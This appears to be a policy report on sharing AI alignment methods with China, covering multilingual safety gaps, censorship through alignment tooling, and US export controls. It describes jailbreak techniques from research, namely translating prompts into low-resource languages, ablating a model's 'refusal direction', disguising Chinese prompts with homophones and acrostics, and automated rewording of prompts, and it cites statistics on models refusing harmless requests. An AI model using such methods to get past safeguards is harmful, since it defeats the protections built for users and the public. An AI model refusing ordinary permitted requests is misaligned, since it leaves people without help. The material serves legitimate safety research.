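A rival that has checked a safety method for sabotage still has to find out whether it works for its own users. A model that learned to refuse a request in English may comply with the same request in another language, because it doesn't treat the two requests as equivalent. A model without this problem may still apply the wrong country's rules, because societies disagree about what counts as a harm, an insult or sensitive advice. More training data can fix the language problem, but fixing the cultural one also requires someone to decide what the rules should be.

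### Why a model may refuse only in English

Models learn most of their languages from web text, which is spread very unevenly across languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. They classed languages with a share above 1%, such as Chinese, as high-resource and those below 0.1%, such as Bengali and Swahili, as low-resource.

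The way a model splits text into tokens makes this worse. Developers choose tokens from character sequences that are common in the training text, so a frequent English word such as "password" usually gets its own token, but few words in a rare language do. Computers store each Telugu character as three bytes, so an unfamiliar eight-character word could take up to 24 tokens, and the model must learn its meaning from these fragments.

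Safety training uses mostly English examples. A model may have learned from the web how to write a fraudulent email in Bengali without training on any examples of refusing to do so in that language. Whether it refuses anyway depends on how similarly it represents the English and Bengali requests internally.

Researchers can test this. As a model reads a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. They call the result the refusal direction. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from any list x:

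x′ = x − (x·r)r

In a two-number example, if r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then x′ is (0, 4). This removes the part of x that signals refusal and keeps the rest.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes taking the refusal direction from English requests and removing it while a model answered harmful requests in other languages. This stopped refusals almost perfectly in languages where the model already refused reliably, which suggests that those languages share a refusal mechanism with English. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages in which the model was at least partly safe worked widely, but those from languages in which it was very unsafe didn't work reliably in any language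 tested.

English safety training can protect people who write in another language, as long as the model links their requests to the same internal signal it uses for English requests. But someone who has the model's weights can find that signal in English and remove refusals in many languages at once.

### The first tests, in 2023

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, then tested them on ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 requests into 12 languages, gave them to GPT-4, and translated its answers back into English. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

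| Language | ChatGPT (Deng and colleagues) | GPT-4 (Deng and colleagues) | GPT-4 (Yong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Zulu | Not tested | Not tested | 53.1% |

The gap between English and Chinese was already small. In the test by Deng and colleagues, it was eight requests out of 315 for GPT-4.

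An attacker who could try all four of the low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues tested would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. The attacker wouldn't need to speak any of them, because Google would translate 1,000 characters for two cents. A weakness in a model's safety training in Zulu therefore endangers people outside Zulu-speaking communities, and a Chinese criminal could exploit it as easily as an American one.

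GPT-4 sometimes seemed safe because it had misunderstood the request. It gave unclear answers to two thirds of the requests in Hmong, a language of southern China and Southeast Asia. In some low-resource languages, it interpreted a request for a hacking script as one about a theatre play. A better model would understand such requests and might then comply, so a low rate of harmful answers in these languages can rise as models improve.

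### Newer models

The gap has since nearly closed for at least one commercial model in widely used languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes a test that mixed English, Spanish and Chinese within harmful prompts. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the prompts in each of the nine language combinations, although a Mistral model was more sensitive to the mix.

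Low-resource languages remain a problem, at least for smaller and older models. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open-weight models refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 English requests but only seven of the Somali ones. These models date from 2024 and have fewer than ten billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But small open-weight models are cheap to run, which makes them attractive in the poorer countries where many low-resource languages are spoken.

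The gap varies a lot between developers. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave harmful responses to 18% of prompts in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well in both. A third model, Aya 101, seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because it understood so little Yoruba.

A developer could close the gap by making its model refuse almost everything in languages it handles badly, so tests also need to include harmless requests. *HealMed* (2026) found few refusals of ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of them, and even the older GPT-4o declined only 2% in Zulu, its worst language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, the small model Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts. A model like that would score well on a test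 made up only of dangerous requests but be nearly useless to a Punjabi speaker.

### A joint test in ten languages

Governments have begun to test this together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China did not take part, although Mandarin and Cantonese were among the ten languages tested. The others were English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay and Telugu.

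The institutes started with about 700 English prompts from three public test sets, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated over 6,000 prompts by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using its Moonshot testing software. Another AI model judged each answer, then human annotators did, and the human verdict counted when the two disagreed.

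Annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. Jailbreaks were the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

One common failure was that the model warned the user and then helped anyway. For example, a user asked in French how to remove an anti-theft tag from a shirt without setting off the alarm. The model warned that this could be illegal, then described three ways to do it if the shirt was second-hand, including one that used a strong magnet.

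The AI judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In Farsi, it tended to miss refusals that came after an explanation, which is the polite order in Farsi. A state that receives an evaluation framework with a built-in AI judge should therefore check the judge's decisions in its own language before trusting the scores.

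The exercise is limited because Singapore ran most prompts only once, most languages had very few annotators, and both models date from 2024. The institutes mainly wanted to develop a common method, and they have since used it again to test AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes this follow-up, which used the same software, eight translated languages, and two AI judges instead of one.

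### What remains of the gap in Chinese

Pretraining data includes plenty of Chinese because Chinese users write a great deal online. In the tests of GPT-4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the gap between English and Chinese on translated requests is a few percentage points at most. But people who want to get around a Chinese filter don't write requests that read like translated English.

*Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) argues that safety systems that work well in English break down on Chinese prompts with disguised wording. It collects 1,897 such prompts, which ask about fraud, drugs, self-harm and violence, or hide behind satire. For example, a user can disguise 密码 (*mìmǎ*, "password") by typing it in Latin letters as "mima", by replacing it with 蜜马 ("honey horse"), which sounds identical, or by splitting the second character into its two parts to get 密石马. A Chinese reader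 would probably understand all three from the context, but a model trained on English refusals may never have seen such tricks.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements in *Who Judges the Judges?*, using a test they wrote in Chinese from the start. They broke a safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote a question and a statement for each, mostly by hand. They then disguised these 538 prompts in 21 ways to produce another 8,877. Four Chinese models, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5, answered all the prompts.

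Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.4% of answers to the plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 11.7% to 30.1% of answers to the disguised prompts. All seven automated judges caught fewer of the unsafe answers when a prompt used an acrostic, in which the first characters of successive lines might spell out the real message.

Yang and colleagues didn't run an English version, and English-language jailbreaks also make models less safe, so these figures don't measure a gap between languages. They do show that the remaining work is on disguised requests. A Chinese developer that received a large set of English refusals would gain little on plain requests, which its models already handle well. It would still have to collect disguised requests in Chinese itself, which Chinese researchers are better placed to do than American ones.

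Harmless requests that sound dangerous also differ between languages. "How do I blow up a balloon?" might trigger a crude English filter, but the Chinese verb for blowing up a balloon, 吹, doesn't suggest an explosion. *CSSBench* (2026) warns that translated English prompts miss the topics that make models refuse needlessly in Chinese, such as indirect talk about politics. A test set translated from English could therefore give a good score to a model that often refuses harmless requests in Chinese.

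### One poem, two labels

One prompt in the joint test is a simple example of the cultural problem. It was meant to check whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, and it concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotator of the Cantonese answers pointed out that the prompt was invalid in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired on 1 January 2016, 50 years after the year he died. In Britain copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

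Suppose a publisher asks a model for the full text of a work to print in an anthology. If the work is still in copyright in Britain but not in Canada, the model should tell a British publisher to get permission but can help a Canadian one. Now suppose a safety test translates the request into Cantonese and keeps its original label, "copyright violation". A Canadian tester who trusted the label would mark down a model that correctly helped and reward one that refused for no reason. The error would then appear in the results as a difference in safety.

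Copyright is easier to handle than insults and prejudice, because a lawyer can look up the answer. *IndicSafe* found that verdicts varied widely between models and languages on prompts about caste, gender discrimination and election rumours. A list of harms written in a country without castes might omit caste, and translating the list would not reveal the omission.

AI judges can add their own biases. In the joint test, the judge accepted an English story about Caleb, who defends his town with illegal ammunition. It rejected a Farsi story with the same plot about a man with an Afghan name, judging that it endorsed illegal weapons.

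Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, measured how much such choices can affect a comparison of American and Chinese models. Their test covers AI for schools and follows Chinese educational rules. It separates harms that most countries recognise, such as dangerous instructions and invasions of privacy, from subjects that are sensitive in China, such as state governance, ethnicity and religion. (Some of the latter are political limits set by the state.)

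GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused between 39.5% and 50.4% of the requests that a model should refuse under the test's criteria, while three of the four general-purpose Chinese models refused at least 94.7%. The gap between the two groups was 28.9 percentage points larger on subjects sensitive in China than on widely recognised harms, so much of the apparent difference in safety came from different rules about what to refuse.

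The Chinese models still refused more even on the widely recognised harms, though by a smaller margin. On jailbreaks, however, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.2%, compared with 43.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Officials in either country could cite only the results that favoured their own side.

### What has to be made again

Testing software and procedures work well across languages and countries. Nine governments and government bodies used the testing software Moonshot in ten languages, even though they did not agree on every label. Training methods also work across languages. Deng and colleagues had a model write safety examples in many languages and trained ChatGPT on them. This cut ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers by about six percentage points on ordinary harmful requests and 21 points on jailbreaks, though it became somewhat less useful.

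The receiver has to supply the labels, many of the examples and the people who judge the answers. Translating the 700 prompts of the joint test into one language would cost only about $3, at Google's price and an assumed 200 characters per prompt. Judging the two models' 1,400 answers by hand would take 70 hours at three minutes each, or about $2,100 at an assumed $30 an hour. A set of 50,000 comparisons for RLHF, at two minutes each and the same hourly rate, would cost about $50,000. Having a second person judge every item would double both judging costs.

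These sums are small for a leading Chinese company, which can also hire as many Chinese speakers as it needs. For a language with few trained annotators, finding them may be harder than paying them. The United States and China both have a reason to share this work, because a good set of example refusals in Zulu would help protect both countries, whichever one paid for it.

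## Can shared alignment techniques be used for censorship?

A developer that can train a model to refuse to give weapons advice can use the same code to make it refuse to write political criticism. Chinese rules already require companies to restrict what their models write about politics. A state considering sharing a technique with China therefore has to ask how much the technique would add to China's existing censorship.

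### One pipeline, two sets of labels

Two developers could use the same RLHF code, one to train a model that doesn't help with weapons and the other to train a model that doesn't criticise the government.

| Step | Labels against weapons advice | Labels against political criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Sample request | Instructions for making nerve gas | An article about the government's slow response to a flood |
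| Answer A | A working recipe | An accurate, critical article |
| Answer B | A polite refusal | A polite refusal |
| Instruction to raters | Prefer the answer that helps less with weapons | Prefer the answer that criticises the government less |
| Raters' usual choice | B | B |
| Guard classifier's label for answer A | Weapons, block | Politics, block |

The reward model learns only from which answer the raters picked. If 90% of them pick the refusal, the formula for predicted preferences fits best when the refusal scores ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than the other answer, whether that answer is the recipe or the article. If the second developer changed its instructions and 90% of the raters picked the article, the same code would score the article about 2.2 higher than the refusal.

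Some limits are easier to train than others. Raters will mostly agree on whether a text explains how to make nerve gas, but they may disagree about whether a complaint about flood defences is an attack on the government. A developer that fears punishment for letting banned content through may tell raters to reject anything doubtful, and the model will then refuse more than the government asked for.

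Changing the limits takes even less work with methods that use written principles, such as Constitutional AI. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally helping censors, notes that a developer can edit the principles without collecting new preference data or retraining a reward model. It adds that in May 2024 China's internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including President Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy.

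### How Chinese rules reach training

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed this process.

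The Measures apply to companies that offer AI to the public in mainland China, but they also regulate how models are trained. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that they cover pretraining data and the labelling of examples, and that regulators can inspect both. He also identified a gap, since a company that only releases a model's weights may not be providing a service to the public.

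A national standard sets numerical requirements for these general duties. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of socialist core values, includes subversion and separatism alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

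| Stage | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing data | Reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Labelling | Have at least one reviewer approve every safety example |
| General test | Keep at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 90% of answers free of them |
| Questions to refuse | Keep at least 500, and refuse at least 95% of those tested |
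| Questions to answer | Keep at least 500, and refuse no more than 5% of those tested |
| Keyword list | Keep at least 10,000 words and update the list every week |

To check refusals, a tester draws at least 300 questions from each of the two 500-question banks. If the tester draws 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 questions from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything about politics. The model has to answer some of these questions in a way that regulators accept.

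The standard also suggests that developers train their models on the safety examples and use the test questions to improve the models. These are ordinary alignment methods. But the list has no separate entry for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although broad entries such as terrorism and national security might cover some cases.

The translators of the standard doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. But Pan and Xu describe an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. According to the regulator, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources during the campaign, and other companies got better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

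### Political categories in guard classifiers

Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier, has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics" alongside its categories for violence, self-harm and illegal acts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the category covers deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or harm society. By that definition, the classifier should allow an accurate article about a government's slow response to a flood.

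Qwen3Guard seems to block more than the definition covers. *TWGuard* (2026) tested its strict setting on text from Taiwan and found 21 harmless examples that it had flagged. Eighteen of them concerned politics, and many were general discussions of public figures. The sample is small, but it fits the two-label example, since a classifier learns from labelled examples and not directly from the definition. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on over 1.19 million examples and had several of its own Qwen models vote on labels for the unlabelled ones. Those models may have passed on their own caution about politics.

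*SingGuard* (2026) describes another classifier with broader political categories. One covers advocacy or plans for "fundamentally changing or overthrowing an existing political system", which could include a peaceful campaign for elections.

Qwen3Guard labels everything it flags with a category, so a Western company could ignore the political flags and keep the rest. Alibaba reports that using Qwen3Guard's outputs as feedback in reinforcement learning made a model substantially safer. A company that trained a model this way would need to be more careful, because the same process could teach the model to avoid politics.

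### How much do Chinese models censor?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. They also found that about 8% of the answers from BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 22% of those from DeepSeek were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

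Most of these models date from 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Matching requests differed only in the city names and the word for the government, which placed the activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table shows how often the four main Chinese models and the four American ones refused the requests in English.

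| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people, all settings | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expressing an opinion, all settings | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues set the petition in China instead, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

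The Chinese models even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The models are less tolerant than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government. Three of the four models correctly identified such criticism as not mobilising anyone about 95% of the time, so they weren't refusing it because they had confused it with mobilisation.

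Counting refusals misses some censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that in one model family, refusals on political topics fell to zero over three generations, while answers that steered the user towards a particular account became more common. Such a model would do well on the standard's test of questions it must answer, although nobody has shown that the standard caused the change.

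Models from other countries also censor. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, in six languages, about political figures. They found refusals or selective omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to each developer's domestic audience.

### Trained to refuse, or trained on censored text?

If Chinese models avoid politics only because censors had already removed the facts from Chinese websites, alignment techniques have little to do with it. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the effects of censored training data from those of alignment techniques.

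Pan and Xu compared the models' answers in Chinese and English, because censored Chinese text should affect answers in Chinese more. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often when the questions were less sensitive (30 questions), so poor technology or general caution can't explain the whole gap. The version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its fewer refusals. Pan and Xu stress that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship.

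Frank examined the internals of nine open-weight models and removed the signal for politically sensitive topics, much as other researchers have removed the signal for refusal. Most of the models he tested then gave accurate answers, so they had learned facts that later training taught them to withhold. One model instead described the wrong historical events. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar signs in DeepSeek, whose written reasoning sometimes contained sensitive material that its final answer left out.

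Censored text also affects AI models, including American ones. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2 13B on Chinese state media. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that after only 6,400 examples, the model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Waight, Yang and colleagues also asked Claude Opus the same political questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answer was more favourable to Beijing 88% of the time. They ran those audits in 2023 and 2024, and Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media more often than older ones.

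This evidence suggests that post-training causes most of the refusals, while censored text contributes to the favourable tone. A model that has never read about an event is more likely to show ignorance or make something up than to apologise and change the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that general caution doesn't explain the pattern of refusals in the Chinese models. But they couldn't tell why the models refuse mere criticism as well as organising. Developers may be avoiding risk because the rules are unclear, safety training on related harms may have made the models refuse political requests too, or the training data may be responsible.

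American safety training can have a similar effect without a government order. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American. On average they refused to produce political criticism 34% of the time for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 made all five requested protest flyers about President Trump and none of the five about Xi. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about Thailand and Cambodia usually cited laws against insulting the king. An American company that shared its refusal data could therefore pass on some political caution by accident.

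### Would another technique make censorship worse?

The argument against sharing is that better alignment gives a government more reliable control. *Position* warns that RLHF and related methods can align a model with the interests of a single actor. The danger extends beyond chatbots to the work of censorship and surveillance, which has always required many people, some of whom leak, stall or refuse. AI systems that reliably follow orders could replace them. The people harmed would mostly be Chinese citizens, who have no say in what the two governments exchange, and a decision based only on the giver's security would ignore that harm.

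The main reply is that China doesn't need the help. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 rules on online content that already required companies to filter what people read. In 2023, BaiChuan refused most of Pan and Xu's questions. In July 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* judged that Chinese developers had restricted their models effectively without spoiling the models' answers to other open-ended questions. China also already has the published techniques, and DeepSeek has used Constitutional AI since at least 2024. Withholding a slightly better version of RLHF would be unlikely to reduce censorship there.

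This reply is convincing for ordinary feedback training and classifiers, but less so for methods that would fix a weakness in today's censorship.

One such weakness is that refusals in Chinese models are easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used an automated system to reword requests that models had refused, with up to 64 attempts for each. In English, the Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5% of them, while Claude and Gemini resisted much better. These results are preliminary, and the requests concerned authoritarian politics in general, not only dissent. If an American company shared the methods behind that resistance, Chinese developers could use them to stop people from getting help with a cyberattack, or from getting an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The methods would matter most against people who keep trying, including terrorists and dissidents, because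 an ordinary user who gives up after one refusal would notice little difference.

Censorship in open-weight models is also easy to undo. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 to show that the same weights can follow different sets of norms, depending on later training and filters. A technique that stopped users from retraining a model to remove its refusals would be very valuable against biological weapons, but it would also have prevented Perplexity from making R1 1776, a version of R1 without the political limits.

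Filtering pretraining data raises the same problem. Frank's models still contained the facts they left out of their answers, but a model trained on no text about an event would have nothing to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge of dangerous biology was hard to restore after filtering. A censor could try the same method on history, although facts about a famous event are probably more widely scattered than those about a pathogen. Users could also still paste a banned article into the prompt.

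Better judgement in models could also help censors. Today's models refuse so much harmless criticism that users can see the limits, and the government loses complaints from which it might have learned about local failures. A model that could apply a detailed written policy accurately would block fewer harmless requests, which would make it less annoying to use and its censorship harder to notice.

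Other safety methods help a censor very little. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is no use for finding political criticism, and neither is a set of refusals about nerve gas. Whoever shares techniques can reduce the risk of misuse by providing narrowly labeled examples, because a censor who wants different limits would have to write new ones. A general method for making a model reliably refuse any chosen kind of request helps the censor more.

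### Why a government that censors may want alignment

A government that wants to control what AI systems write also has reason to worry about systems it can't control at all. According to Zhao, China's internet regulator called on 1 September 2026 for vigilance over advanced models that escape from test environments. A technique that keeps a model within its developer's limits helps with both problems, so the wish for control may persuade Chinese officials to adopt alignment techniques.

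Sheehan gives some evidence that regulatory tools built for censorship can also be used for safety. China's early AI rules were meant to protect its existing controls on information. Regulators have since used the same tools, such as registration, testing and technical standards, to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin work on safeguards for agents. If they wanted models to refuse help with pathogens, they could add a 32nd risk to the standard, with its own test questions, and companies already have the staff and procedures to deal with it.

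Companies will put most of their effort into what regulators check. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment's finding that the regulator's audits of language models focused strongly on answers about politically sensitive subjects. Unless regulators test for dangerous biology or loss of control just as seriously, a shared technique may improve political censorship before it improves safety.

Aligning a model with a government's wishes also protects other countries from only some dangers. A Chinese model that reliably followed orders would be less likely to escape its developers' control and accidentally damage foreign networks. But if the Chinese government ordered it to attack those networks, it would also be more likely to comply.

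## What does export control law allow?

A company or university that owns a safety method has to obey export control law even when its government wants a rival state to have the method. American law lets anyone publish an alignment technique to the whole world, including China, but teaching the same technique privately to a Chinese company may require a licence. Since June 2026, it has also been unclear when letting a foreigner use a model over the internet requires a licence.

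### What counts as technology and as an export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It can be intangible, so a training recipe counts whether it is in a file or in an engineer's head.

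BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats the second kind, called a "deemed export", as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A release can be a conversation or a look at some plans, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, an American physics laboratory. Permanent residents and refugees count as US persons, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. So an engineer in San Francisco who describes an unpublished way of training refusals to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China if the colleague is on a work visa, but not if the colleague has a green card.

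Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one does depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items. Everything else under the EAR is classed as EAR99 and can go to most recipients in China without a licence. The list has no entry for RLHF, refusal data or guard classifiers, so most alignment techniques probably belong in EAR99, and the engineer's conversation would then be a legal export.

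### Why a public paper differs from a private lesson

Published information is outside the EAR. Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include open subscriptions, public libraries, open conferences and posting on a public website.

Suppose an American laboratory finds a training method that makes refusals much harder to get around. It could share the method with Z.ai, which the Commerce Department added to its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations in January 2025.

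- If the laboratory posts a paper, Z.ai's engineers can read it the same day, and nobody needs a licence.
- If it instead teaches them the same content in a closed meeting, the content is unpublished, and the laboratory needs a licence because Z.ai is on the list. Holding the meeting in California probably wouldn't help, since a release inside the country also counts.
- If it posts the paper in the morning and holds the meeting in the afternoon, it can repeat anything in the paper. But an engineer might ask which jumps in the reward score mean that training has gone wrong. If the answer isn't in the paper, giving it could break the law.

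The unwritten know-how that is hardest to send is therefore also the hardest to send legally.

Section 734.8 excludes fundamental research, meaning research whose results are normally published and shared widely, and which the researchers haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. This lets a university team discuss unfinished work that it intends to publish. It helps companies much less, because a company that keeps its best methods secret can't claim that it intends to publish them. The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. If the team starts with controlled software, giving that software to a foreign member may still require a licence.

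These exclusions protect open science, but they are poorly suited to safety methods. A careful state would share a test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons with only a few trusted people in the rival country, but the law makes that harder than publishing the test, which would also make it available to criminals.

### Who may not receive help

For many organisations on the Entity List, exporters need a licence to send anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and the Commerce Department usually applies a presumption of denial. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list, a year after the academy had co-hosted AI safety talks between Chinese and Western scientists. The list can therefore keep unpublished safety methods from some of the Chinese organisations most interested in them.

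US persons also need a licence to support certain foreign military-intelligence organisations, including China's, or programmes for weapons of mass destruction, even if they transfer no item subject to the EAR. Support includes any service they know may help such an organisation or programme. An American consultant who explained a public alignment paper to a Chinese military-intelligence unit without a licence could break this rule, even though the unit could freely download the paper.

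The Treasury imposes sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. China is not under a general embargo, so they restrict dealings only with people and companies that the Treasury names. Americans generally can't provide services to those it has fully blocked. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Berman Amendment bars the government from using the statute to control "informational materials". But the Treasury has applied this more readily to finished works than to help with making them. In 2003 it told IEEE, an international engineering society, that some editing of papers from Iran required a licence, and it didn't accept the society's peer review and ordinary editing until 2004. If the Treasury fully blocked the Chinese developers accused of distillation, their engineers could still read American papers, but Americans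 would probably need a licence to run a workshop for them.

### The Bernstein case

The right to publish also has some constitutional protection. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*, two of three judges on a federal appeals court held that source code can be a form of expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

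The court later withdrew its decision in *Bernstein* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Lawyers still cite the withdrawn decision, but it binds no court. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the rules.

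An alignment paper would be easy to defend on these grounds, and the source code of an evaluation framework would be fairly easy. Model weights would be harder to defend, because the judges in *Bernstein* stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights that way.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but not published weights.

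Even this entry would not have covered most safety tools. The usual estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, built on a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a rescission, but the control stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. A BIS rule on advanced chips then took effect on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that this rule formally removed the control, 4E091.

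No entry on the list now covers model weights as such, but that doesn't put closed weights outside the EAR. Handing them over is probably still a release of technology, so a developer would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List.

The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to get the computing power they need to adopt a safety method. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes one notable exception, for systems that recommend products or content, but mentions none for safety research. Exporters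 must also consider whether a data centre's customer is training models for a Chinese company, so the same limit could affect a laboratory in a third country that retrained a Chinese model to make it safer.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

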